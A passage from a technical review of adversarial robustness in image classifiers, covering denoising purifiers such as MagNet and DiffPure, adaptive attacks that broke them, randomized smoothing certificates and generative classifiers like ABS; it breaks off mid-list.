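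Camuto and colleagues found that certain VAEs that resist maximum-damage attacks are also good at removing noise. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that training a network to remove noise makes it resist attacks. The DnCNN results are a clear reason not to assume that it does.

A useful comparison would include several noise levels and test each model on both clean and noisy images, since DnCNN's robustness differed so much between the two. It would also need to compare models with similar reconstruction quality, because training with heavy noise can make a DAE blur fine detail, which can be mistaken for robustness.

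## Denoisers placed in front of a classifier

A denoiser that blurs fine detail restores images badly, but it may still be useful in front of a classifier, because classification requires only enough detail to get the label right. Researchers have tried this form of input purification since at least 2014. With a denoiser r and a classifier f, the defended system computes f(r(x)). Most of the results depend on whether the attacker computed the perturbation against f alone or against f(r(x)).

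### An autoencoder as a filter

Gu and Rigazio generated adversarial MNIST digits for four small classifiers, which misclassified almost all of them. Passing the same digits through a DAE trained only on Gaussian noise eliminated most of the errors. Gu and Rigazio then attacked an autoencoder and its classifier as one network and measured the average distortion needed to cause a misclassification.

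| Classifier | Error, no filter | Error, DAE trained with noise 0.1 | Error, DAE trained with noise 0.5 | Distortion to fool classifier alone | Distortion to fool autoencoder and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 99.9% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 99.9% | 4.9% | 10.6% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder features | 99.6% | 11.5% | 16.3% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
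| Convolutional | 100% | 9.1% | 15.3% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

Fooling the combined network took 41% to 60% less distortion than fooling the classifier alone. The figures in the last column are for an autoencoder trained on adversarial digits. Gu and Rigazio report the same weakness for the ordinary DAE but give no figures.

A denoiser that removes perturbations can still make a system easier to attack, because the attacker's gradient passes through the denoiser too, and the denoiser stretches some directions. Suppose a classifier changes its label when a score falls by 1, and the score falls by up to 12 for each unit the input moves. The attacker has to move the input by 0.083. If the denoiser stretches that direction by a factor of 1.7, a movement of 0.049 is enough. Even a perfect denoiser has to be steep somewhere between two different clean images. Gu and Rigazio also suggest that the autoencoder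 adds blind spots of its own because its training takes no account of what the classifier needs.

### The same idea with opposite results

*Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal, 2018) reports a far better result for a DAE. The defence raised accuracy on MNIST under FGSM perturbations from 13.76% to 95.55%, averaged over L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.5.

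The "semi-white-box" attacker in Sahay and colleagues' tests knew the classifier's architecture and training data but nothing about the DAE. Gu and Rigazio report the same test in the middle columns of their table and a white-box test in the last column. Sahay and colleagues left out the white-box test because they thought an attacker was very unlikely to know so much.

The average can't measure robustness to a competent attacker, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every pixel of every digit the same mid-grey, and no system can classify much more than 10% of those images correctly. The DAE scored well because FGSM produces a recognisable pattern, which it had learned to remove. Half of its training images were FGSM examples computed on a classifier of the same design as the one under attack. Attacks did more damage in what Sahay and colleagues call the black-box case, where the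 attacker knew less about the classifier and computed the perturbations on a different network. The average then fell to 78.37%.

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) protects a classifier with a reformer and detectors. The reformer is an autoencoder that pulls an input towards the normal images it trained on, and the detectors reject inputs too far from those images, as measured, for instance, by reconstruction error. When the attacker didn't know MagNet's weights, accuracy on MNIST was above 99% under nine of ten attacks. Meng and Chen also reported that when they gave the attacker the reformer's weights, every adversarial example fooled it.

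The MagNet paper concluded that white-box defence was too hard and proposed a "grey-box" test instead, in which the attacker knows the classifier and knows that MagNet is in place, but doesn't know MagNet's weights. To make those weights harder to guess, MagNet trains several autoencoders and picks one at random for each input. This raised accuracy from 0% to 80% under an attack by Carlini and Wagner.

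Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, then defeated MagNet under its own rules:

1. Train 32 autoencoders of the same kind as MagNet's. These share no weights with the defender's.
2. Search for one small perturbation that makes the classifier give the chosen wrong label after any of the 32 has processed the image.
3. Add a penalty for setting off the detectors, with a stricter threshold than MagNet's.
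4. Send the result to the real MagNet.

The attack on MagNet succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. MagNet made the attacker's job only slightly harder. The average L2 distortion was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for attacks on the undefended classifier. Keeping the autoencoder's weights secret barely helped, because autoencoders trained on the same data for the same purpose have similar weaknesses.

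The same paper shows that APE-GAN, a cleaning network trained on FGSM examples, can enlarge a perturbation. Carlini and Wagner attacked it together with its classifier and succeeded every time. The adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before cleaning and 5.8 afterwards.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Two defences from 2018 replaced the autoencoder with a search. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, goes through the image in order and changes each pixel to the most probable value within a set distance of its value in the input. The probabilities come from PixelCNN, a density model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Song and colleagues report that this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack they tried. Defense-GAN, by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, uses a generative adversarial network's generator, which turns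 codes into realistic images. It searches for the code whose image is closest to the input and gives that image to the classifier in place of the input.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both rely on a search, which is hard to differentiate. PixelDefend picks the best value from a list thousands of times in sequence, and Defense-GAN runs gradient descent, with restarts, for every image. The original tests of both defenses mostly used attacks that ignored the search.

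*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gets around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the purifier forwards, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the original input as if the purifier had done nothing. This approximation is reasonable because a good purifier returns an image close to its input. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

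Defense-GAN held up better: the same attack succeeded on only 45% of MNIST images. But the paper also found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs. A perfect search of those outputs would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would still misclassify it. Much of Defense-GAN's remaining resistance therefore came from an imperfect search, which is a weak basis for a defence.

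### VAEs and discrete codes

*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) has the same problem. Its vector-quantised VAE protected a radio-signal classifier much better than an ordinary VAE did. The researchers call the attacks white-box, but the gradients they describe go through the classifier only, so neither VAE faced an adaptive attack.

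An attacker can differentiate through both networks of the ordinary VAE and average over the encoder's noise, so the classifier's 54% accuracy under PGD probably overstates its robustness.

The quantised VAE is harder to judge. It describes each signal with 64 entries from a list of 128 vectors, which compresses it about 146 times and leaves little capacity to encode a faint perturbation. Quantisation also blocks gradients. If the entries are 0 and 1 and the quantiser picks the nearer one, an input of 0.45 becomes 0, and the slope of the output there is zero. Increasing the input by 0.1 would change the output to 1, but the gradient gives a standard attack no information about that change.

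The paper includes a fairer test of the idea, in which the attack targeted the whole of a classifier with a built-in quantiser. Accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1 was about 90%, compared with about 33% for the same classifier without a quantiser, and accuracy on clean signals was only half a percentage point lower. This is encouraging, but the quantiser selects its entries partly at random, and the attack used only one gradient per step. A convincing test would average gradients over the random selections and replace the quantiser with a smooth approximation when computing them.

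### Diffusion purification

The best-known modern purifier is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a diffusion model trained on clean images:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the input, as if the model were partway through its noising process.
2. Run the model's reverse process to remove the noise in many small steps, each of which follows an estimate of the density gradient.
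3. Classify the result.

A common setting uses the first 100 of 1,000 noising steps. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.17, more than five times an L∞ budget of 8/255. Noise this strong is meant to mask the perturbation while leaving the object recognisable. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise grows.

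They reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a budget at which the classifier alone gets nothing right, and claimed a large improvement over earlier defences. They acknowledged that the method is too slow for real-time use and doesn't handle changes to an image's colours.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" (Nie et al., 2022) tried to attack the whole system, denoiser and classifier together, which many earlier papers had not done. Backpropagation through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory because it stores the intermediate results of every step. The paper therefore used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

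Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, changed only how the attack's gradient was computed, backpropagating through a shortened copy of the purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. Accuracy under PGD fell from 74.38% with the adjoint method to 46.84%. They also found that PGD, averaged over random draws, lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack, the standard suite Nie and colleagues had used, which left accuracy at 63.60%.

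In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed exact gradients through the full process. Their program saves only the image after each step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time. This keeps memory use constant regardless of the number of steps, but roughly doubles the running time. They applied the method to DiffPure and to a defence that takes 1,500 small random steps towards higher density under an energy-based model, a type of density model.

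The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. GDMP is another diffusion purifier, and DISCO cleans images with a network that rebuilds them from local features.

| Defence | Earlier test | Accuracy | Later test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint gradients | 70.6% | Shortened copy (Lee and Kim) | 46.8% |
| DiffPure | Adjoint gradients | 70.6% | Exact gradients (Du and colleagues) | 42.8% |
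| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | Shortened copy (Lee and Kim) | 24.1% |
| Energy-based model | BPDA | 54.9% | Exact gradients (Du and colleagues) | 6.1% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | Direct gradients (Lee and Kim) | 0% |

The two later figures for DiffPure come from samples of about 500 images each, so the four-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. The fall from 70.6% is much too large for that. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Du and colleagues tested 100 images at a budget of 4/255 and measured 22% and 34% with two classifiers. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% and 44.39%.

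BPDA exposed PixelDefend's weakness, but it overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. Du and colleagues' version of DiffPure scored 86% under BPDA and 42% under PGD with exact gradients. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this is because a diffusion purifier changes even clean images a lot, so treating it as if it left them unchanged gives the attacker a bad gradient. The choice of gradient can matter more than the number of attack steps. In a small experiment in *Keep It Real* (2025), a diffusion purifier scored 69% against an attack that took its gradients from a U-Net, and 28% on average against one that backpropagated through the entire defence.

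Lee and Kim also found the same result as Gu and Rigazio in a defence called SODEF. Under attack with correct gradients, its accuracy was 49.28%, below the 53.69% of the classifier it was supposed to protect.

DiffPure is still useful, since about 42% is far better than zero and the defence doesn't require retraining the classifier. But the original comparison with adversarial training no longer holds. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues reported 70.69% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, using a larger classifier that they trained adversarially on images from a diffusion model. On this evidence, diffusion models have helped more by generating training data than by filtering inputs.

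How well a purifier works also depends on the images it was trained on. When Du and colleagues protected the CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food, accuracy under attack was 8%. It was 35% with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and 38% with one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### What the purifier does to the image

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals, increasing the average L2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. This contradicts the usual explanation that purification brings the attacked image back towards the clean one.

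Most of that movement comes from the purifier's own random noise, which adds new fine detail. This movement needn't harm classification as long as the object stays the same. Robustness depends more on how far apart the purifier leaves two inputs that started close together. Liu and Wei fixed the random draws and passed many slightly different copies of an image through the model. The radius of the cloud of copies shrank from 1.00 to 0.24, so a small perturbation kept about a quarter of its size on average.

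This shrinkage predicts accuracy under attack quite well when the draws are fixed. With 10 noising steps, perturbations kept 55% of their size and accuracy was 0.1%. With 100 steps they kept 23% and accuracy was 23.7%, and with 150 steps they kept 20% and accuracy was 35.3%. More noise gives more protection, but it also destroys more of the picture. *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar test in which the attacker didn't know the draws. Going from 100 to 150 steps raised accuracy under attack from 42% to 49% and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 88%.

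Liu and Wei's analysis also predicts which perturbations survive denoising. Like the best denoiser for Gaussian data, the model largely preserves changes that resemble natural variation, so an attacker who knows this can choose perturbations of that kind.

### Does the randomness count?

DiffPure draws fresh noise for every image, so an attacker who has all the weights still doesn't know exactly what the purifier will do. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They built a version of DiffPure with a smaller network and told the attacker some or all of the random draws in advance.

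| Draws the attacker knows | Accuracy, CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Noise added to the input | 45.4% |
| Noise in the reverse steps | 35.3% |
| All | 16.8% |

Liu and Wei independently ran the same kind of test. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7% when they fixed the draws. When the attacker didn't know the draws but averaged over many, accuracy was 59.3%.

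These researchers disagree about what the gap means. Liu and Wei call it gradient masking. An attacker who averages over draws finds a perturbation for the average purifier, but then faces a single draw. Liu and Wei found that this perturbation has a correlation of 0.17 with the best one for that draw, compared with 0.08 for a perturbation made for a different draw, so averaging helps only a little.

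Liu and colleagues think randomness gives some real protection. They let the attacker target 128 known sets of random draws at once. The classifier's loss rose much less than when the attacker targeted only one set, which suggests that no single perturbation works well against every set. However, this was a one-step attack on 128 images, and a longer search might find a perturbation that works better across the sets.

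Gradient masking hides harmful perturbations from the attacker. When the purifier draws fresh noise each time, a perturbation is reliably harmful only if it works on most draws, and one tailored to a known draw usually doesn't. The fall to 16.8% therefore doesn't by itself show masking, but it does show how little the purifier removes once its noise is predictable. The better evidence for masking is that accuracy keeps falling as the attacker averages gradients over more draws. On Liu and colleagues' smaller model, accuracy was 60% with one draw per gradient, 47% with ten, and 41% with 20 draws and ten times as many attack steps.

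Du and colleagues avoid the mismatch that Liu and Wei describe. They define the defence as the average over many draws and approximate it with 50, so the attack targets the same defence that the test measures. DiffPure still scored about 42%, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain that figure. However, the attack used only 20 draws per gradient, and a stronger one might succeed more often. Recent papers such as *AMRM-Pure* (2026) use a similar setup, with exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws.

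The fixed-draw figures apply if an attacker can predict the random seed. If the noise is secret and fresh, they overstate the attacker's chance of success on a single attempt, but the attacker may get several attempts. If a perturbed image fools the system on 30% of draws, someone who can submit it five times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Averaging over many draws before answering prevents attackers from gaining this advantage by resubmitting.

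Purifiers that removed perturbations better would depend less on randomness. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models on adversarial perturbations reshaped to look like Gaussian noise. This raised DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.9% to 55.8% under their stronger attack. On ImageNet, the same method raised a diffusion purifier's accuracy only from 35.3% to 35.8%.

### A vote that comes with a proof

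Averaging over random draws also makes a robustness guarantee possible. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee for randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into a more stable one. The method adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 norm below

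R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the result of the vote. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two probit values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof uses the same worst case as Camuto and colleagues' VAE bound, a classifier with a flat decision boundary. A perturbation shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. For this classifier, a shift of 0.64 can lower pA from 0.9 to 0.5 and raise pB from 0.1 to 0.5, which ties the vote. Any other classifier with the same initial probabilities can withstand at least as large a shift.

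The proof assumes nothing about gradients or how the attacker searches, so a better attack can't break it. But it needs the probabilities, which the program can only estimate by sampling. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, then pA is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is at most about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. A certificate that large takes 100,000 classifier runs per image.

More noise increases the radius only if the classifier can still classify the noisy copies reliably. If σ doubles to 1 but pA falls to 0.7 and pB rises to 0.3, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.52. Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images, so putting a denoiser in front helps. The theorem still holds because it applies to any function from images to labels, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. Training on random noise prepares a denoiser poorly for an attack, but it suits this use because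 the inputs do contain random noise.

Salman, Sun and colleagues introduced this combination in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020). They trained denoisers to suit existing classifiers, including ones they could only query. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier without training either. They matched the noise level to a timestep of the diffusion process and denoised each copy in one step.

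The table shows the share of ImageNet images that each system labels correctly with a certified L2 radius of 0.5.

| System under the vote | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 classifier | 4% |
| Same classifier with a trained denoiser, query access only (2020) | 31% |
| Same classifier with a trained denoiser, full access (2020) | 33% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images (2019) | 49% |
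| Diffusion model and a larger classifier (2022) | 71% |

The first three rows show the denoiser's contribution most clearly because they all use the same classifier. The jump to 71% comes partly from a much stronger classifier. In *DensePure* (2022), Xiao, Chen and colleagues ran the reverse process several times on each noisy copy and took a vote over the results. They report a further average improvement of 7% on ImageNet, but their method needs even more computation.

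DiffPure as normally used has no such certificate. It also adds noise and then removes it, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it classifies one random result instead of taking a vote over many.

The certified radius is also much smaller than the budgets in the attack experiments. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each value by 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. An attack that uses the full L∞ budget of 4/255 on every value has an L2 length of about 6.1, twelve times the radius in the table.

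## Classifying with one density model per class

After a purifier cleans an image, an ordinary discriminative classifier still assigns the label. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argue that such defences fail partly because this classifier is as easy to fool as before. A generative classifier avoids the discriminative step by choosing the class under which the input is most probable.

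A discriminative classifier can rely on any feature, however faint, that separates cats from dogs in the training images, and ignore everything else. A density model of dog images has to account for every pixel, so a faint pattern added to a photograph of a cat shouldn't outweigh the cat's ears and whiskers.

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) calls the assumption behind this the "off-manifold" conjecture. It holds that adversarial examples lie far from the data manifold, the thin surface that natural images occupy, so a good density model should assign them low likelihood. Gilmer and colleagues challenged the conjecture in 2018 with an artificial task, classifying points on spheres, in which adversarial examples could lie on the manifold.

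Even where the conjecture holds, it doesn't guarantee the right label. An image far from the manifold is improbable under every class, and the classifier still picks the least improbable one. The label stays correct only if the perturbation doesn't lower the likelihood under the right class much more than under a wrong one. Otherwise, the model can at best reject the input as unlikely.

### An early counterexample

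Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 on the MP-DBM (multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine), a density model with layers of hidden variables. They chose it because it classifies digits well on its own and has a differentiable inference procedure. Many other generative models needed a discriminative classifier on top, so a successful attack might have exploited only that classifier.

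The MP-DBM misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, it misclassified 97.5%, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network trained without adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model resistant, though some other form of generative training might still do so. In their closing summary, they state more broadly that models of the input distribution are not resistant, but results from one model on one dataset support only the narrower conclusion.

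The same paper reports a more encouraging result for a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose score for each class falls with distance from a template, much as a Gaussian density does. The same attack fooled it on 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Under the off-manifold argument, a model should behave this way far from its data. But the network was a poor classifier, and the researchers couldn't train deeper versions that both resisted attack and fitted the training set.

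### Analysis by synthesis

Schott and colleagues built a generative classifier from VAEs, which they call analysis by synthesis (ABS). They train ten VAEs, each on the images of one digit. Because an attacker could target the encoders, they use these only in training. To classify an image x, the program does the following:

1. For each digit's VAE, try 8,000 random codes and keep the one that explains x best.
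2. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Compute the digit's score, ℓ(x) = log p(x|z) − KL(N(z, s²I) ‖ N(0, I)), where z is the improved code and s is a fixed width.
4. Pick the digit with the highest score.

The score is an ELBO, except that it evaluates the reconstruction at one code instead of averaging over many. Scores for different digits are comparable only if they fall short of the true log-likelihoods by similar amounts. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program rescales and exponentiates them, then adds a small constant to each. Without the constant, an image that resembles no digit could still get a confident label, because one tiny likelihood can be many times larger than another.

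The Gaussian decoder makes the scores stable. If G(z) is the image the decoder produces from z, log p(x|z) equals −‖G(z) − x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Ignoring the prior penalty, ABS therefore picks the digit whose VAE can produce the image closest to the input. Suppose the closest image from the VAE for 4s is at an L2 distance of 4 from the input, and the closest from the VAE for 9s is at a distance of 6. A perturbation of length ε can increase the first distance to at most 4 + ε and reduce the second to no less than 6 − ε, so the label can't change while ε is below 1.

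Schott and colleagues derive a bound of this kind that includes the prior penalty. It averages 0.69 over the MNIST test set, compared with 0.48 for an earlier guarantee by Hein and Andriushchenko. But the bound is valid only if the search finds the closest image that each wrong digit's VAE can produce. If it misses a closer one, the true margin is smaller. Schott and colleagues say the search comes very close because the latent space is small and smooth, so 0.69 is a good estimate but not a guarantee.

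They attacked ABS and several other models under three norms, including L0, which counts how many pixels change. "Adversarially trained" refers to a network by Madry and colleagues, then the best-known defence. Binary ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white. Each cell gives the accuracy under the strongest attack found for each image.

| Model | Clean | L2, 1.5 | L∞, 0.3 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
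| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Same type of network with rounding | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS did much better than the others under L2 and, with Binary ABS, under L0. Its 8% accuracy under L∞ is less surprising given that changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4, and half the digits are already misclassified by a distance of 2.3.

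Binary ABS does far better under L∞, but much of the improvement seems to come from rounding, since rounding also raises the convolutional network's accuracy from 0% to 64%. Rounding works because nearly every MNIST pixel is close to black or white. Under L2, rounding helps the attacker, who can flip a black pixel to white by raising it only to 0.5. The adversarially trained network has the best L∞ accuracy at 0.3, the budget it was trained for. The median perturbation needed to fool it was 0.34, versus 0.44 for Binary ABS, so a slightly larger budget would reverse their order.

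Many of the L2 examples that fooled ABS looked like digits halfway between two classes, and the formula for the score suggests why. If the best codes stay fixed, a perturbation δ changes the gap between the right digit's score and the wrong digit's by δ · (G_right − G_wrong)/σ². The attacker therefore does best by erasing strokes of the right digit and adding strokes of the wrong one, changes that a person can see.

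ABS has no simple gradient for an attacker to follow, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may give it an unfair advantage. To compensate, they used numerically estimated gradients, attacks that need only the model's labels, and a special attack that moves the image towards the best reconstruction under the nearest wrong digit. The special attack alone left accuracy at 85% under L2, and the other attacks lowered it further.

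The method didn't extend to natural images. A preliminary version classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The method is also slow because it decodes 80,000 random codes for each MNIST image, and every additional class needs another VAE.

### Models whose label comes from somewhere else

Li and colleagues kept the encoders, which made classification much cheaper, and compared generative with discriminative classifiers. All of their models have an image x, a label y and a hidden code z, but they connect these variables differently. In the most robust generative model, called GBZ, the code generates both the image and the label:

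p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z).

In its discriminative counterpart, DBX, the image determines the code and the code determines the label, so the probability of the image does not affect the decision. To classify an image, the generative models sample ten codes for each possible label and use them to estimate log p(x, y).

The white-box attacks were FGSM, PGD and MIM (a version of PGD with momentum) under L∞, and Carlini–Wagner under L2. Li and colleagues also used attacks computed on substitute networks and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. The generative models generally did better than the discriminative ones, two of which failed on MNIST even against FGSM at ε = 0.2.

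Many of the generative models were still easy to fool. With an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, GBZ kept 31% accuracy under PGD but only 5% under MIM. The other three generative models kept between 2% and 9%. Factors other than density modelling also affected robustness. DBX was fairly robust to FGSM, and shrinking the code made bottleneck models harder to attack under L∞.

On CIFAR-10, two of the fully generative models classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly, so Li and colleagues ran the main comparison on natural images with just two classes, aeroplanes and frogs, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. At ε = 0.1, GBZ kept 66% accuracy under PGD and 38% under MIM on images that all the models had classified correctly before the attack.

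For all ten classes, a pretrained discriminative network, VGG16, extracted features from the image, and the generative classifier modelled those features instead of the pixels. This hybrid brought clean accuracy to about 90% and improved robustness over VGG16 alone.

Tramèr and colleagues examined GBZ and its CIFAR-10 hybrid in 2020. For each class, the score combines four terms: the reconstruction error, the code's probability under the prior, its probability under the encoder, and how well the code predicts the label. Only the label term differed much between classes, so the density terms had little influence on the decision.

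They therefore ran PGD against the label term alone, averaging over 100 sampled codes instead of ten. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST (ε = 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255). Another attack on the hybrid left out the generative part and succeeded every time by changing the image until its VGG16 features matched those of an image from another class.

Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking by comparing PGD with SPSA. PGD was the stronger attack, so they concluded that masking was unlikely. But SPSA estimates the gradient of the same scores that PGD uses, so this comparison couldn't show that a different loss would work better.

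This break is weaker evidence about the robustness of ABS, which has no separate part that predicts the label from the code. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether their attacks work on other generative classifiers, including ABS.

Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, use one VAE for all classes. Its prior is a mixture of Gaussians, with one component per class. Training minimises

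‖x − g(f(x) + η)‖² + α‖f(x) − μ_y‖²,

where f is the encoder, g is the decoder, η is random noise of fixed size and μ_y is the centre of the correct class's component. The label of a new image is the class whose centre is nearest to its code. The system rejects the image if the code is too far from that centre or the reconstruction is too far from the image.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that an attacker who passes one of these checks will fail another. To get a 4 classified as a 9, the attacker has to move its code near the centre for 9s. The decoder then produces a 9, which doesn't match the input, so the reconstruction error reveals the attack. This argument requires that no code near the centre for 9s decodes to something that looks like the attacked 4, and that the rejection threshold is smaller than the distance between the attacked 4 and the decoded 9. A VAE with blurry reconstructions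 needs a higher threshold to accept ordinary images, which also lets through attacks with larger reconstruction errors.

As in the work of Li and colleagues, the density model doesn't protect the label, which comes from the encoder. Schott and colleagues avoided using the encoder at test time because it is vulnerable. Ghosh and colleagues do use the decoder to relabel rejected images, with a latent search similar to ABS's. They say their tests on MNIST, SVHN and a set of object photographs included end-to-end white-box attacks, but Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, say that these results cover only the relatively weak FGSM.

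### How little of the likelihood concerns the class

Suppose "cat" and "dog" are equally common classes, and a photograph of a cat has a log-likelihood of −90 under the "cat" model and −95 under the "dog" model. The 5-nat gap gives odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1, in favour of "cat", yet an attacker only has to overcome those 5 nats to change the label. If a perturbation lowers the log-likelihoods to −190 for "cat" and −189 for "dog", the image becomes far less likely under both classes, as the off-manifold conjecture predicts, but the classifier now labels it "dog".

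Fetaya and colleagues explain why training doesn't do more to widen this gap. If an image comes from one of C equally common classes, knowing its label shortens its description by at most log₂ C bits, or 3.3 bits for ten classes. Their best density model for CIFAR-10 uses about 3.5 bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, or about 10,700 bits in total. A model that ignores the label therefore does only about 0.03% worse on its training objective.

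The models were normalising flows, which turn an image into a code through invertible steps and can therefore compute its likelihood exactly. Trained on likelihood alone, a flow with a separate code distribution for each class had only 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Giving the label extra weight in training raised accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the density model, whose description length rose from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per value, an increase of about 215 bits per image.

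A classifier can be nearly certain of a label even when the log-likelihoods under different classes differ only slightly. With ten classes, 99.999% confidence requires the right class to lead each of the others by about 14 nats, while the log-likelihood of the whole image is in the thousands. Fetaya and colleagues found that images were almost as likely under the most likely wrong label as under the right one.

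A classifier with a small gap between classes can still be robust if perturbations change that gap slowly, since changes that affect all classes equally cancel out. In ABS, the squared distances limit how fast the gap can change, but a flow has no such limit built in. On MNIST at an L2 budget of 1.5, the Boundary attack, which needs only the model's labels and no gradients, fooled the flows on 80% to 82% of images. ABS was fooled, or was already wrong, on only 17%. The two papers may have run the attack differently, but missing gradients can't easily explain so large a difference. The way ABS measures distance may contribute more to its robustness than how well it models density. Plain nearest-neighbour classification, which uses no density model, also did far better than a convolutional network under L2.

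Fetaya and colleagues also blended pairs of images from different classes. An even blend of two photographs is not a natural image, so a good density model should assign it low likelihood. On MNIST, likelihood dropped sharply between the two digits, but on CIFAR-10 the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs.

To find out why, they pasted MNIST digits onto backgrounds from CIFAR-10. The digits were as easy to recognise as before, and the classifier was 98% accurate, but the model again assigned blends as high a likelihood as real images. The problem therefore comes from detail unrelated to the class. This detail accounts for most of the likelihood, so the density model learns too little about what separates the classes.

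### A nearly perfect density model can still fail

Fetaya and colleagues show that a better density model is not always the answer by constructing a high-dimensional example in which a nearly perfect one fails. Almost all of class A lies in a thin shell with radius between 1 and 1 + Δ, and a tiny share lies inside the ball of radius 1. Class B lies mostly in a distant shell, with an even smaller share inside the same ball. The model matches the distribution of class B exactly, but for class A it spreads the probability evenly over the ball and the thin shell together.

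With 784 dimensions and Δ = 0.1, the ball makes up only about one part in 10³² of that combined volume, so the model correctly puts almost all of class A in the shell. Suppose the true shares inside the ball are 1 in 10,000 for class A and 1 in a million for class B. The KL divergence of the model from the data is then only about 0.003 nats. But inside the ball, the true odds are 100 to 1 in favor of A, while the model classifies points as B with overwhelming confidence.

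An attacker can take almost any point from class A and move it inwards by at most 0.1 to make the model classify it as B. The model assigns the new point a higher likelihood than the original, so a check for low likelihood wouldn't flag the change. Real models don't necessarily make this mistake. The example shows only that a small average error in the density doesn't guarantee robustness, because an attacker can seek out regions too rare to affect the average.

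### A limit for every classifier

Fetaya and colleagues' example requires a flaw in the model. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derive a limit that applies even to a perfect one. They make three assumptions:

- A generator g produces each image from a code z, which follows a standard Gaussian in d dimensions.
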